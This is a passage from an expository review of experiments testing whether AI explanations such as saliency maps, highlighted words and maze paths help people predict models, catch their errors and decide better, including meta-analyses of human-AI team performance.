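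Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map on three tasks, with about 240 crowd workers per task after exclusions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new photographs, without maps. Each person belonged to only one group, which removed the problem of practice. One group never saw maps. Another saw maps that marked visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues defined the usefulness of a method as a ratio:

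Utility = (accuracy after training with maps) / (accuracy after training without maps)

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Three of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions of its outputs. With the best method, Grad-CAM, people predicted 84% of the outputs correctly in the last round, compared with 63% without maps. The irrelevant maps brought no improvement. The second classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which most lay people cannot do. Three methods helped here too, though less, and only SmoothGrad helped with both classifiers. No method helped with the third classifier, which often confused red foxes with kit foxes and had misclassified half of the photographs that participants saw.

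Colin and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether unfaithful maps caused the failure with the foxes, but the results did not explain it. On the other two tasks, some of the maps that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful.

They proposed instead that the maps failed because they do not show what about the highlighted pixels matters, as with the photograph of the lighthouse. People can guess this when a map highlights snow, but it is harder when the map highlights a fox's ear, because the ears of the two species look much alike. In line with this explanation, the maps helped less on tasks where the highlighted regions of the two categories were more alike, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. But there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways too, so the correlation is not conclusive.

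### Explanations that are partly wrong

Saliency methods that differ in faithfulness also produce maps that look different, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness, which they call correctness, while keeping the look of the explanations the same. They invented both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined the output.

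Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants random curves, each 200 points long. To each curve, they had added a peak or a valley 30 points wide. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. The researchers varied the heatmap's position so that it overlapped the added peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and assigned about fifty people to each level.

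Participants practised on twenty curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's class for twenty more without it. The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test but did not reveal the answer, because it looked the same over a peak as over a valley.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the true stretch | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

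Guessing would score 50%, so at 70% overlap people had lost most of their ability to predict the AI. The drops from full overlap to 70% and to 55% were both statistically significant. The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. Everyone saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the shifted ones misled people or failed to help them.

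Even perfect heatmaps helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and many of the rest stayed near chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only twelve of those 23 named the right one. Nine described a wrong pattern and two gave none. Some of these eleven may have understood more than they could say, because an abstract rule about curves is hard to put into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap successfully without grasping the rule. People also overestimated what they had learned. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group predicted it barely better than chance.

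### Changing the output by editing the input

A participant may know that certain words push a hotel review towards the label "fake" without knowing whether those words will outweigh the rest of the review. Asking participants to predict the label does not measure this partial knowledge. Arora and colleagues therefore gave 173 crowd workers a second task. After guessing whether a model had labelled a review genuine or fake, participants had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its label. They were not allowed to change what the review said about the stay. They could see the model's confidence change with every edit. Most groups saw highlighted words during practice, but not in the test.

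None of the explanations helped people guess the label. Accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group, even though the average participant had seen the model's response to about 225 versions of the reviews.

The groups did differ on the editing task. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, people who had practised without explanations flipped the label of 12% of the test reviews. Practising with highlights from LIME (8%) or from integrated gradients, another feature attribution method (14%), made no significant difference. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate the BERT classifier, and gave one group highlights from this imitation together with the twenty words that counted most towards each label. That group flipped 32% of the test reviews, apparently because people could apply a list of words that matter across all reviews to new ones. But the group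 predicted the classifier's labels no better than people without explanations.

Researchers now also use counterfactual simulation to study language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to edited yes-or-no questions. People predicted better after reading the model's explanation of its original answer, and how much better depended on the kind of edit. Other recent experiments save time and money by using a second language model instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak stand-ins but misled strong ones, so results from a stand-in may not hold for people.

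### Predicting the model and catching its errors

Someone who checks a model's work can usually see its output, so they don't need to predict it. Being able to predict the model helps them catch errors only if they also know something about the right answer. For example, a person who has learned that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in a photograph will expect it to mislabel a husky in snow, and can check such photographs more carefully. But unaided people can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, so even someone who could predict Arora and colleagues' review classifier perfectly would often be unable to say which of its labels were wrong.

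Baer and colleagues accept that an explanation may help people predict a model without improving their decisions. But they think an explanation that cannot help people predict a model in a simple setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That is plausible for most explanations, but not all. The imaginary system that highlights punctuation marks whenever the classifier is wrong would help people reject errors without helping them predict how the classifier will label the next review.

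People also find a model's errors harder to predict than its successes. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, participants correctly predicted 79% of the outcomes when the classifier had rightly reported the animal, 47% when it had reported an animal that was not there, and 37% when it had missed one. Overall, they expected the classifier to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. The comparison is rough because these figures combine people with and without saliency maps, and the test had no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported that the animal was absent.

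In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 crowd workers three blocks of twenty photographs, mostly of sports. For each photograph, participants said whether it was about baseball and predicted whether an image classifier would classify it as baseball. From the second block on, one group also saw the four images closest to the photograph according to features the classifier used.

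In the last block, people with these neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, and people without them predicted 12.8. The difference was highly significant, but the classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the category the classifier had chosen, and tended to mislead people when they belonged to another.

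The people who saw neighbours became worse at recognizing baseball themselves. They labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first block but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Seeing neighbours improved their predictions of the classifier but impaired the judgement they would have needed to catch its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also found, in their experiment with the plates of food, that two explanations can help people predict a model's output equally well but differ in how many errors they expose. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) that Arora and colleagues describe, people could predict the output of a property-valuation model that used two features but could not correct its mistakes.

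## Judging single predictions with highlighted features

In the most common kind of experiment, a person sees a case, a model's output and an explanation that highlights some of the words, pixels or columns, and then makes the final decision. The person only has to judge whether the model's answer is right in that case, not understand how the model works in general. The first results looked promising.

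### Early gains on fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowd workers to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. According to Alufaisan and colleagues, people did better when a prediction came with an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. But as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, the model by itself was more accurate than any of the teams. They found the same problem in other experiments on explanations:

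| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Fake hotel reviews (follow-up study) | 54.6% right | 86.3% right | 74.0% right |
| High or low income | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| House prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

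The two hotel-review studies used a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) and models built on BERT. In every row, people's accuracy moved closer to the model's but did not reach it.

People can make such gains simply by deferring to the model. When a person and a model disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the model's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of an unaided person. If their errors are independent, the share of disagreements in which the model is right is

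*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)]

With Lai and Tan's figures, this share is 86%. Anything that made people defer to the model more often, even showing its prediction in larger type, would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if they still couldn't recognize the model's errors.

### An experiment with an evenly matched model

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that deferring to the classifier more often would help people very little. On the beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. By the same formula, the classifier would be right in only 54% of disagreements, so participants needed some way to tell when it was right.

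The experiment also included fifty Amazon book reviews and twenty LSAT questions. A RoBERTa model was right on 84% of the book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In a pilot study, unaided people had scored 85% and 67%, respectively. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about a hundred in each group. After each answer, all participants learned whether they had been right.

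One group worked alone. Another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted on separate data to reflect how often the model was right. The remaining groups saw the recommendation, the confidence and one of three explanations:

- **Single-sided:** The explanation supported only the recommended answer.
- **Two-sided:** It also supported the model's second choice, in a different colour on the reviews.
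- **Adaptive:** It was single-sided when the model was confident and two-sided when it was not.

For the reviews, LIME selected the highlighted words, except in an additional group that saw adaptive highlights one of the researchers had chosen by hand. For the LSAT questions, all the explanations were short written arguments that the researchers had prepared.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
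| Person alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Person with recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| Person with recommendation, confidence and single-sided highlights | 88% |

On all three tasks, every group that had the model's help was more accurate than either people or the model alone. But no type of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing only the model's recommendation and confidence. For single-sided explanations, the *p*-values were .24 on beer reviews, .22 on book reviews and .64 on LSAT questions.

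A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the true effect of the beer-review highlights between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.5 points. This range rules out a gain of much practical value on these fifty reviews, but other reviews might give a different result.

The confidence scores were hard to improve on because they already showed where most of the errors were. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold for adaptive explanations at the median confidence, which was about 89% on the beer reviews. The classifier misjudged one of the 25 reviews above the threshold and seven of the 25 below it.

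A participant who accepted every recommendation above the threshold and ignored the model below it would get 24 of the more confident cases right. If they were right on 82% of the others, they would get another 20 or 21, for a total accuracy of 89%. The group shown confidence scores also achieved 89%, though the match may be a coincidence, since people probably also find the low-confidence reviews harder. Only 22% of 409 participants mentioned the AI's confidence when describing how they had used it.

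### What happened when the model was wrong

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, single-sided explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The classifier was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the eight.

The book reviews were an exception to this pattern, because people with single-sided highlights were 5% more accurate when the classifier was wrong than people who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The classifier was wrong on only eight of the fifty reviews, so this added less than one percentage point to their overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues report no significance tests for any of these comparisons between right and wrong outputs. There were only eight errors in each set of reviews and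 seven in the LSAT set, so the results could depend on those particular items.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the classifier's mistakes on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less. In the descriptions they analysed, 30% of participants with book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of those with beer reviews and 11% of those with LSAT questions. One participant with book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice "after I got 2 incorrect answers". Another, with beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed every recommendation.

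But elsewhere in the paper, they write that the model's errors overlapped with people's more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's errors were easy to see. Researchers who later reanalysed the review tasks considered what people knew that the model did not.

Two-sided explanations were meant to prevent the harm from single-sided ones. In one example, the classifier wrongly labelled a book review positive with 62.7% confidence. The interface highlighted the most positive sentence and, as a counterargument, the most negative one. In a pilot study with a simpler classifier, two-sided highlights raised agreement with wrong recommendations by less than single-sided highlights did, but they were less useful when the recommendation was right.

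Adaptive explanations were meant to combine the benefits of both. They made people less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve accuracy. The classifier was right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews below the confidence threshold, so participants who became more suspicious risked rejecting many correct answers. Above the threshold, the classifier was wrong once, and participants saw no counterargument to that recommendation.

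The quality of the highlights did not seem to be the problem either, since hand-picked highlights did not improve decisions significantly more than LIME's. Yet among participants who judged beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. As in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, the ratings poorly predicted how well people decided.

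Some participants also used the highlights to read faster rather than to check the model. This was true of 27% of those who said they had used the highlights with beer reviews and 32% with book reviews. Only 17% used them to check the model's reasoning, and just 2% did so on the LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes more effort.

### Rules, house prices and answers from language models

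Bansal and colleagues tested highlights in text, and Alufaisan and colleagues got a similar result with if-then rules for tables of personal data. Ten out of a hundred people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model on the cases they were given, compared with four out of a hundred of those who also saw rules. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The rules did not significantly change how long people took to decide or how confident they felt. People may have ignored the rules, or the rules may have been quick to read. In the two groups that had help from the AI, 80 participants described using the personal data without mentioning the AI, while 16 said they had mainly followed it.

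The gains on hotel reviews and photographs of food are more likely due to the models' accuracy than to how intuitive the data are. Both models were far more accurate than people, so people made better decisions by deferring to them more. Alufaisan and colleagues wondered whether explanations help only when people find the data highly intuitive. The beer reviews are evidence against this, because anyone can understand a beer review, yet highlights did not improve people's decisions about them. Hotel reviews, where explanations did help, are easy to read but very hard to classify.

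But explanations may not help even when the model predicts better than people do. In the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, crowd workers estimated house prices using regression models, which calculate a price from features of the property. The models' average error was far smaller than that of unaided people. Yet according to Alufaisan and colleagues, the explanations overloaded participants with information and made them less able to detect the models' mistakes. An explanation can therefore make errors harder to notice by taking up people's attention, even if it does not persuade them that the model is right.

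More recent work with language models has also found no clear benefit. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw highlights from one of two feature attribution methods or highlights chosen by people. Others saw written explanations from people or from ChatGPT, and two control groups saw no explanation. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

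Participants who trusted the AI less, and were less satisfied with its explanations, tended to perform better. Participants rated the highlights from integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness and trust, but those who saw them scored highest. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because half the AI's answers were wrong, which made distrust a good strategy. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, people gained by trusting a model that was nearly always right.

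### Heatmaps on images

Enough experiments have used images to compare different kinds of tasks. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. The maps improved performance in 26 of these studies, made no difference in 33 and reduced it in 14. These counts total more than 47 because a single study could report different effects in different conditions.

These 47 studies include tasks in which people predicted the model's output or looked for faults in it. Maps helped less often when people had to judge the image itself. They did not help people decide whether a photograph of an everyday object matched a label, perhaps because the task was too easy. Two studies reported gains on simple classification tasks, but they compared maps with random guessing or randomly selected parts of the image.

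Harder tasks did not make the maps more useful. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2020), saliency maps did not improve lay people's estimates of the ages of faces. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but could not convert what they saw, such as wrinkles, into an age. In another experiment, maps made people worse at identifying dog breeds in photographs altered to fool the classifier. People who do not know the breeds have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, and a map may encourage them to accept it.

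Experts did not generally benefit either. Maps usually failed to help doctors classify medical images, and they did not help specialists find mines in sonar images. In one medical study, maps helped doctors when the model was right but also led them to see disease in normal images.

More broadly, saliency maps helped people judge images only when the model was right, but tended to give more help to people studying the model itself when it was wrong. For instance, a highlighted patch can show a doctor where a tumour is, or show a developer that a classifier relied on the background. But if the model is wrong, the doctor may mistake highlighted healthy tissue for a sign of disease.

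Maps did help people learn to classify images themselves. In two studies, participants who saw maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories later classified new images more accurately. In one study of experienced chess players, maps from one of the three methods tested helped them choose better moves, but maps from the other two led them to choose worse ones.

Counting studies doesn't measure how large these effects are. Müller deliberately included small and weak studies, and only 53% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Some studies may have found no benefit because they were too small to detect one, and some of the reported benefits may be due to chance.

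### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects instead of counting studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To put different measures on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*:

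*g* = *J* · (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ is the average performance of people with the AI, *M*₂ is the average performance of the comparison group, *s* is their pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that people with the AI did better than the comparison group by half a standard deviation on average.

People with an AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone in each experiment (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison tests for complementary performance, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

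They then tested whether these results depended on features of the experiments. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They think researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide a task.

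### What a null result can mean

A null result across such varied experiments is evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably improve decisions. If explanations had large benefits on most tasks, an analysis of 370 effect sizes would probably have detected them. Some kinds of explanation could still be useful.

The analysis compares conditions with and without explanations, many of them from different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues did not require experiments to have a prediction-only baseline. The conditions with explanations may have involved harder tasks, better models or less skilled participants, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of explanations or create the appearance of one.

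The average can also hide opposite effects. If explanations raised *g* by 0.3 in half the experiments and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect would be zero, even though explanations mattered in every experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their results for synergy, so most of the variation came from real differences between experiments. They suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

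An analysis that pools overall accuracy would also miss changes like the one in the beer review task, where people who saw single-sided highlights accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covers fewer studies but offers a more direct comparison, between people who saw an AI's outputs with explanations and people who saw its outputs alone. According to Pafla and colleagues, Schemmer's team found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant effect of explanations on classification performance. This is better evidence about what explanations add, but nine studies are too few to separate the effects of different designs.

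A newer analysis appears to favour explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gain over people working alone was larger in conditions with explanations (*p* = .002).

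But a comparison with people working alone cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, and the systems that gave explanations may also have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their comparison cannot establish a causal effect. It was exploratory, and they did not correct for making several comparisons.

### Feedback and learning

People might need practice with feedback before they can benefit from an explanation. For example, only someone who learns the right answer after each case can discover that the label is often wrong when a beer's colour is highlighted.

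Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined this possibility in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session without practice or feedback, and the median number of cases was thirty. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on participants' answers.

The reanalysis gave the following estimates of synergy for conditions with explanations. The intervals are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

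| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In conditions without explanations, feedback had no clear association with synergy. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. In three studies with data on individual answers, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals.

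However, two of the ten papers with feedback, by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, found no significant benefit from explanations. Both gave feedback to everyone and compared people who saw explanations with people who did not. Bansal and colleagues' participants also achieved complementary performance without explanations, probably in part because the model was about as accurate as they were. The positive estimate for feedback with explanations may therefore be partly due to people and models being similarly accurate.

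Berger and colleagues checked for such alternatives by adding each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had studied to their analysis, one at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all twelve versions. This makes it less likely that any one feature explains the result, but several together still could. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally. To find out whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive feedback, explanations, both, or neither, and measure how each group's acceptance of right and wrong outputs changes from the first cases to the last.

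## The effort of checking an explanation

A participant who sees highlighted words in a beer review can check the classifier's answer by reading the whole review, or save time by simply agreeing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that choices like this explain some of the overreliance in earlier experiments. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and agree with the AI when the effort is too great.

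Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *q* the chance that a person who checks will end up with the right answer, *V* the value of a right answer to that person, and *k* the cost of the effort. In a simplified version of the account, people check when

(*q* − *p*) · *V* > *k*

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, checking always leads to the right answer, and a right answer earns ten cents. Checking then earns an extra two cents per case on average. Someone who would rather lose two cents than study the case for a minute will accept the AI's answer without checking. This account doesn't require people to do the calculation consciously.

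An explanation that makes checking easier lowers *k*, so more people check and overreliance falls. If studying the explanation takes as much work as doing the task unaided, neither *k* nor overreliance changes. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this happened in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, where judging each listed ingredient takes about as much effort as judging the whole plate.

A rival view is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, explanations with no useful content raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. The two views predict different effects on overreliance:

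| Change | If people weigh effort | If explanations signal competence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation that is hard to check | No change | More overreliance |
| Adding an explanation that is easy to check, on a hard task | Less overreliance | More overreliance |
| Paying more for right answers | Less overreliance | No clear prediction |

Both could be partly true. If an explanation makes the AI seem more competent, people will overestimate *p*, and checking will seem less worthwhile.

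### Mazes with a simulated AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed crowd workers mazes with four possible exits and asked which was the true one. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies.

One kind of explanation highlighted a path from the start to the exit the AI suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error. Another gave the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Participants first practised with feedback, then did the test without it.

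The five studies involved 731 people. The first compared highlighted paths against no explanation at each level of difficulty, and the second compared them against written directions. In the fourth, all participants solved hard mazes and earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other.

The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, since one interval reaches 153, too high for a difference in percentage points. On that assumption, the table shows how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were in the first condition than in the second.

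| Conditions compared | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
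| One cent against fifty cents | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 means that someone who accepted half of the wrong answers to hard mazes without an explanation would accept only about 15% of them with a highlighted path. The paths also made people more accurate overall on the hard mazes. In the fourth study, highlighted paths reduced overreliance even more, with an odds ratio of about 12.

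The evidence that explanations help less on easy mazes is much weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted no difference on easy mazes and count their result as confirming this, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. They also analysed the hard mazes separately, so they did not directly test whether the paths helped more there than on easy ones.

Written directions describe the same route as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace them through the maze step by step. At every level of difficulty, people given written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. This counts against the view that any explanation makes an AI seem more competent. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the researchers had deliberately removed cues that might affect trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions",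 emphasizing that participants could reject them, and not revealing the AI's accuracy. A signal of competence might influence people more in an ordinary product.

The third study tested explanations that made errors obvious. For 16 people, the path stopped where the AI had gone through a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong answer. The study shows that people reject an answer once they see that it is wrong, but showing them this is easier with a simulated AI than with a real one. Software can only change the colour at the right place if it detects that the path has gone through a wall, and a real AI that detected this could have looked for another route.

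Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies with a question-answering task based on Wikipedia. The AI highlighted its answer in a text of either one or five paragraphs. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not seem large. They thought the longer text was not hard enough, since people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words. That may be right, but it also suggests that many everyday tasks, unlike a big maze, are not much harder to solve than to check.

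### Putting a price on an explanation

If people weigh effort against reward, they should be willing to give up some pay for an explanation that saves them work. The fifth study measured this willingness in 76 people, using a method from psychology called cognitive effort discounting.

Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits. If they chose the explanation, the next offer was meant to be lower, and if they turned it down, the next offer was higher. After five choices, the researchers assumed that the person found both options equally attractive at the last offer. If that offer was 70 credits, the explanation was worth 30 credits to that person.

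People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions (interval 10 to 28). These differences match the pattern in overreliance, as the account predicts.

The sums were tiny, though, because 100 credits were worth ten cents on medium mazes and five cents on easy ones. Under the paper's pricing rule, someone who always chose the explanation would see the offer fall from 50 to 25 and then rise to 37.5, when it should keep falling. If the software followed this rule, the study would have understated how much the people who most wanted explanations valued them. It therefore gives better evidence about which explanations people preferred than about how much they valued them.

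### Explanations that settle the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

They compare the maze to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. Someone looking for a way through a maze may have to try every corridor, but someone checking a drawn route only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

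Perfect verification would allow a person to accept every right answer and solve only the remaining cases alone. Let *m* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. If their errors are independent,

Team accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*) · *h*

Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time. It would still raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%. With the accuracies from the maze studies, the formula gives a combined accuracy of almost 97%.

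Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and explains the diagnosis with a heatmap. If the map highlights an artefact outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but it may still be correct, so she has to read the scan from scratch and saves no time. If the map highlights a shadow inside the lung, she still has to decide whether the shadow is cancer, which is the question she started with.

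Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people verify an answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the review is positive overall, and the same was true of the review of the beer that the reviewer poured down the sink.

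A route through a maze isn't always enough to check an answer about the maze. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest routes to all three.

To support their theory, they list 29 experimental results, most of them from studies of feature attributions. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24. Two of those three came from Bansal and colleagues, where people did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence.

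The list shows that the theory fits past results, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after those results were public. Some of the 24 also involved an AI far more accurate than people, which makes complementary performance difficult with any explanation. A stronger test would classify new explanations first and then measure whether they help.

In the maze studies, written directions did not reduce overreliance, even though a patient reader could have used them to find every error. Being able to verify an answer in principle is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how the interface presents the explanation.

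Fok and Weld, like Hullman and colleagues, object to treating every accepted AI error as a failure of judgement. They would instead ask whether following the AI was the better strategy at the time. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. In the earlier formula, *q* would have to exceed 99.999% for checking to be worth any effort.

### When the right answer is unclear

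A person must also know enough to recognize a right answer. For a maze, it's enough to know that a path can't cross a wall. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied decisions that differ in how clear the answer is rather than how much work it takes to find.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier suggested a profession. For 97 participants, the interface also highlighted the words LIME identified as most important for and against the suggestion.

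The researchers measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

With five professions, *a* is at least 0.2, so *d* runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when people choose as if they were guessing at random. If 84% choose the same profession, *d* is 0.2, and if 52% do, it is 0.6.

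Zhang and colleagues selected 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong and on which most volunteers in a preliminary study disagreed with it. Each participant judged nine of these alone and the other five with the AI's suggestion, mixed with 14 biographies that the AI got right.

People accepted more wrong suggestions as the biographies got harder, and the increase was steeper for those who saw highlights (*p* = .039 for the difference). On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without them, but on the hardest ones this advantage disappeared or slightly reversed.

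The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, the difference between people with and without highlights was not significant in any group (*p* = .14, .21 and .59). The effect of highlights on how often people chose the right profession did not depend significantly on difficulty either (*p* = .12). The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for chance differences between biographies, so the result could depend on the 14 biographies used.

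This finding is compatible with the maze studies, in which explanations helped on hard tasks, because the tasks are hard for different reasons. A hard maze has one correct exit that anyone can find with enough patience, and a highlighted path removes most of the work. A hard biography, though no longer than an easy one, fits more than one profession, and highlighting the word "patients" does not help someone decide between a physician and a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues point out that many medical images are difficult in the same way.

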